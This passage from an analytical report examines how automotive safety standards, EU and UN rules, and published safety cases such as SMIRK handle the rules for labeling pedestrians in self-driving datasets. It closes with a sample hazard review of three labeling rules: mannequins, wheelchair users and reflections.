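The most specific automotive document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. Its clause on data covers datasets from safety analysis and requirements through verification, validation and maintenance. According to Hawkins, developers must analyze how a dataset's shortcomings could violate safety requirements, specify countermeasures, and trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. ISO has listed a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, as abandoned (stage code 00.98) since March 2026.

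Published examples of ISO/PAS 8800 in use mostly check whether labels conform to a rule. Abbaspour and colleagues write a dataset requirement that annotated pedestrians be at most 70% hidden, but they don't justify that limit. In their test cases, pedestrians who are 69.8%, 69.9% or 70.0% hidden pass, and those who are 70.1% hidden fail. If the hood of a parked car hides everything below 0.9 meters, the limit excludes anyone shorter than 1.29 meters, roughly the height of an eight-year-old. The precision is also unrealistic, because 0.1 percentage points is about a millimeter for a child 1.1 meters tall.

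In the BSI example, Hawkins validates the box rule for hidden signs by training annotators and checking a random sample of their boxes, which shows whether they followed the rule. Hawkins also changes a definition, merging warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife into one class because they were too rare to meet a requirement for equal numbers of each sign. The merger satisfies the data requirement, but the example has no analysis of whether a vehicle should respond differently to a sign for deer than to one for ducks. The nuScenes team likewise merged and dropped classes partly because they were rare.

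*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has the clearest example of a labeling rule derived from a safety requirement. AMLAS is a method for building safety cases, developed at the University of York. It starts from the premise that developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, a particular problem for rare events such as accidents. In the example, a system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimeters. The labeling instructions must therefore define a pedestrian's position, including for people who are partly hidden. The suggested rule is to record the part of the body closest to the roadway.

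For an adult half a meter wide, the side nearest the road is 25 centimeters from the middle of the body. If annotators marked the middle instead of that side, their labels would be off by 25 centimeters, half of the 50-centimeter tolerance, before the detector made any error.

Under AMLAS, developers must also write a report that justifies their data requirements, and experts may review it. If they reuse an existing dataset, they may need to check that its labels suit the new purpose. For a company that trained on a public driving dataset, that would mean checking whether the dataset's definition of a pedestrian fits its vehicle. However, AMLAS sorts data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, so a team could write several requirements under each heading without checking that definition.

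UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, addresses the list of classes more directly. Developers must define a perception ontology, the set of things the system must tell apart, and argue that it adequately covers the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. An assessor could use this requirement to ask about wheelchair users or people on scooters. It is less clear whether it covers finer rules, such as when a passenger stepping out of a car becomes a pedestrian.

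| Document | Format | Accuracy of labels | Whether the definition is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAM OpenLABEL | yes | no | left to the user |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | no | yes | no |
| ISO 21448 | no | indirectly | if analysts trace a hazard to a rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | no | yes | if the dataset safety analysis covers it |
| AMLAS | no | yes | if a safety requirement depends on it |
| UL 4600 | no | yes | for the list of classes |

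Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A standard that defined "pedestrian" for every vehicle would be wrong for some, since a highway truck and a sidewalk delivery robot need different rules. But the vagueness also lets a company follow all of these documents carefully without ever discussing a particular labeling rule as a safety decision.

### European law and UN rules

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to follow appropriate practices when preparing data, including annotation and labeling. They must also consider their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", which could plausibly include the definition of a pedestrian. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe labeling procedures where relevant.

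These duties do not apply directly to cars that need type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's main vehicle laws, from most of the Act. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those vehicle laws. Labeling duties could therefore apply to cars later through vehicle regulation, but the Act sets no date for this.

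In 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for other high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, but Article 10 will not apply directly to type-approved vehicles on either date because of their exemption.

UN vehicle rules, which many countries use for type approval, mainly test what a vehicle does. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it, and the approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety documentation. The pedestrian test doesn't cover a child half hidden by a parked car. A broader regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle forum scheduled for a vote in June 2026, would rely more heavily on a safety case and on audits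 of how the manufacturer manages safety. An auditor could ask to see labeling instructions under either regulation, but neither appears to require separate approval of them.

The mannequin rule can also conflict with the UN tests. Under UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, the test pedestrian is a soft dummy. A detector that had learned to reject every lifelike figure could fail, so a company that leaves mannequins unlabeled may need an exception for test dummies. Passing the test would then be weaker evidence that the detector recognizes people, because it may have learned to recognize the dummy itself.

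### Evidence that someone reviewed a rule

SMIRK is the best public example of labeling rules that went through a safety review. At a workshop on hazards, the team identified two that involve the detector: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. They derived requirements for the detector from these hazards and requirements for the data from those. Three of the data requirements concern labels:

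- Each box must include the entire pedestrian.
- No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so.
- Every pedestrian must have a correct label.

A table in the safety case links all three to a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimeters. The team then held a formal inspection of the data specification. Reviewers who worked in automotive research and development read it individually, met two weeks later to compare findings, and then checked the corrections. A similar inspection of the system requirements led to two new requirements, that the software must recognize pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance.

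Even so, the inspected label rules are ambiguous. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns these into a box. If a pedestrian is only partly in view at the edge of the image, the box presumably covers only the visible part, although the written rule requires it to cover the entire person. In one of the team's examples, a pedestrian is nearly out of view, and the labeled box is much larger than the visible arm, probably because of a single pixel below it. The detector's smaller box overlaps the labeled one too little and counts as an error, though the team points out that braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been on a collision course.

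The 10% tolerance also suits some uses better than others. For an adult half a meter wide, it allows 5 centimeters of extra width, well within the 50-centimeter requirement. For an adult 1.7 meters tall, it allows 17 centimeters of extra height, all of which could be below the feet. In that case, software that calculates distance from the bottom of the box, using a camera 1.5 meters above the road, would place a pedestrian 50 meters away at 45 meters. SMIRK avoids this problem because its radar measures distance. A team that copied the rule without the radar might not notice that the rule no longer supports the requirement.

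The SMIRK team also avoided most of the hard questions about definitions. Its pedestrians are eight upright figures from the simulator's catalog, which appear at most one at a time on a rural road with no other traffic. The team states that the system isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road. No annotator had to decide whether a figure was a mannequin or whether a cyclist was still riding. The safety case therefore shows that a team can review labeling rules, but not how well the process works with human annotators and a busy street.

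There is much less evidence from companies. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the framework for its safety case, which covers the whole development process. Aurora explains separately that teams must provide traceable evidence for each claim, and that the company then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. An assessor checking a claim about pedestrian detection could well examine the labeling instructions. We can't tell from these documents whether that has happened, because they describe the review process but don't include the evidence for individual claims.

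The interview studies by Saeeda and colleagues and by Heyn and colleagues mention no session in which safety engineers approved a definition. The checks Fong and colleagues describe for nuScenes all concern label accuracy, which is a reasonable focus for a research dataset that doesn't control a vehicle.

Deepen AI, an annotation vendor, says in *The Safety Case for Data Quality* that most organizations have not treated their annotation pipeline as part of functional safety, although a strict reading of ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in car electronics, would include it. The company would benefit if customers agreed, so its claim is weak evidence about the industry, but it is consistent with the mostly ad hoc process that a supplier's researcher described to Saeeda and colleagues.

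No public document shows a company reviewing a rule about mannequins, wheelchair users or half-hidden children as a safety requirement for a vehicle on the road. That doesn't prove no company has done so. Safety cases contain trade secrets and can become evidence in lawsuits, so companies have reasons to keep even a careful review private, and outsiders can't tell whether one took place.

### How many projects publish their instructions

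Outsiders could review the rules if projects published them, but many research projects don't, even in fields with less commercial secrecy. Rädsch and colleagues examined two years of medical-imaging competitions registered with MICCAI, the field's largest society. The society's reporting guideline asks organizers for their labeling instructions or a link to them, yet 76% of the competitions didn't report any.

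*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that trained software to classify Twitter posts. Of the 74 papers that used new human labels, 35 (47%) gave no information about instructions, 32 described definitions or examples, and 7 apparently gave annotators only the text of the question. The study checked whether papers described their instructions, which is a lower standard than publishing them. Authors rarely mention things they didn't do, so the 47% could include projects that had no instructions as well as projects that had them but didn't describe them.

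Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for driving datasets. The instructions for nuScenes, nuImages, PandaSet and Waymo's dataset are public, but these well-known datasets may be better documented than most. Chang and colleagues tried and failed to obtain the instructions for COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages, three of the most widely used general image datasets. None of this shows how carmakers label their own data.

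Rädsch and colleagues want annotation instructions published so that people who train models know how annotators handled cases such as partly hidden objects, and can decide what they want and adapt the model. Chang and colleagues also favor publishing them, and point out that researchers could build a new test set for ImageNet, a large image collection, only because they could reuse the original instructions. An independent safety assessor would need the instructions both to judge a company's definition of a pedestrian and to label new test data the same way.

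Publication isn't a safety review, of course, but reviewing a public rule doesn't require the company's permission.

### A sample review of three rules

Analysts can assess a labeling rule the same way as any other possible cause of a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the hazard and operability study, in which analysts use guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to think of ways a dataset could fail. For a labeling rule, "no" could mean a person without a label, "less" a box that is too small, and "wrong" a person put in a class that is expected to move differently. Analysts then work out what the vehicle would do, how often the situation occurs, and what would reduce the risk.

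The table applies this to three rules from public datasets and relabeling projects. A company would need its own traffic data and knowledge of its planner to reach firm conclusions.

| Rule | Detection error | Hazard | Exposure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave mannequins unlabeled (Waymo) | Misses people who stand still | The car doesn't slow before someone steps out | Any shopping street, but few close lookalikes | Separate class, and tests on motionless people |
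| Drop wheelchair users from the benchmark classes (nuScenes) | Misses wheelchair users | The planner doesn't expect them to cross | About 1 for every 440 scored pedestrian boxes | Map them to pedestrians and report their results separately |
| Label reflections as people (Ma and colleagues, for COCO) | Reports people behind glass | Needless braking | Low on straight streets | Separate class |

Borg and colleagues rated the hazards of missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly for a car with a driver. They considered a missed pedestrian somewhat more severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. The driver has almost no chance to prevent needless braking. In a driverless car, nobody can brake when the system misses a pedestrian, so the same labeling rule can be acceptable in one vehicle and not in the other.

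Leaving mannequins unlabeled prevents little unnecessary braking in SMIRK, which responds only to objects on a collision course less than 4 seconds away. Most mannequins stand on a sidewalk or behind a window, so they would rarely make it brake even if the detector reported them as pedestrians. The main exception is on a bend, where the car briefly points at the sidewalk. The rule is more useful for a driverless car, which may slow for anyone near the curb, but the benefit is mostly to comfort and traffic flow.

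The rule could make the detector less sensitive to people who stand still. Engineers can measure this by comparing its miss rates for motionless and walking people of similar size in the image. If the rule noticeably raises the miss rate for motionless people, a few needless slowdowns outside shops would be better than the missed detections. A separate class lets the company make that choice for each vehicle. The reviewer should also record what the decision assumes about the planner, because the decision would need another review if an update changed how the planner treats unclassified objects.

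Wheelchair users are rare in the nuScenes dataset, but if its proportions held elsewhere, a fleet that passed a million pedestrians a day would pass about 2,300 wheelchair users. Another sensor might still detect each of them as an obstacle, but the planner might not expect that obstacle to cross.

The fix is a one-line change to the class mapping, followed by retraining. The *PMMA* tests suggest it would help. Showing that it worked is harder, because a miss rate below 1% would need 300 wheelchair users to support it, and nuScenes may contain as few as 13. A reviewer could approve the new mapping immediately, because it is clearly better than the old one, and leave the claim about wheelchair users open until the company has collected more test data.

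Shop windows on a straight street run parallel to the road, so a person reflected in them appears away from the car's path. A glass building that faces the car at the end of a street doesn't shift reflections sideways, so a person reflected straight ahead is also in line with the car, either in front of it, where braking is right, or behind it. Angled glass, such as on the outside of a bend, is more dangerous because it can make a person on the sidewalk appear straight ahead.

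The company could estimate the exposure by searching its recordings for detections behind mapped building fronts and counting how many affected the planned path. If almost none did, this rule could wait until after the other two. The planner could also ignore people who appear behind a mapped wall, but that fix would create a new hazard wherever the map was out of date or the wall had an open door.
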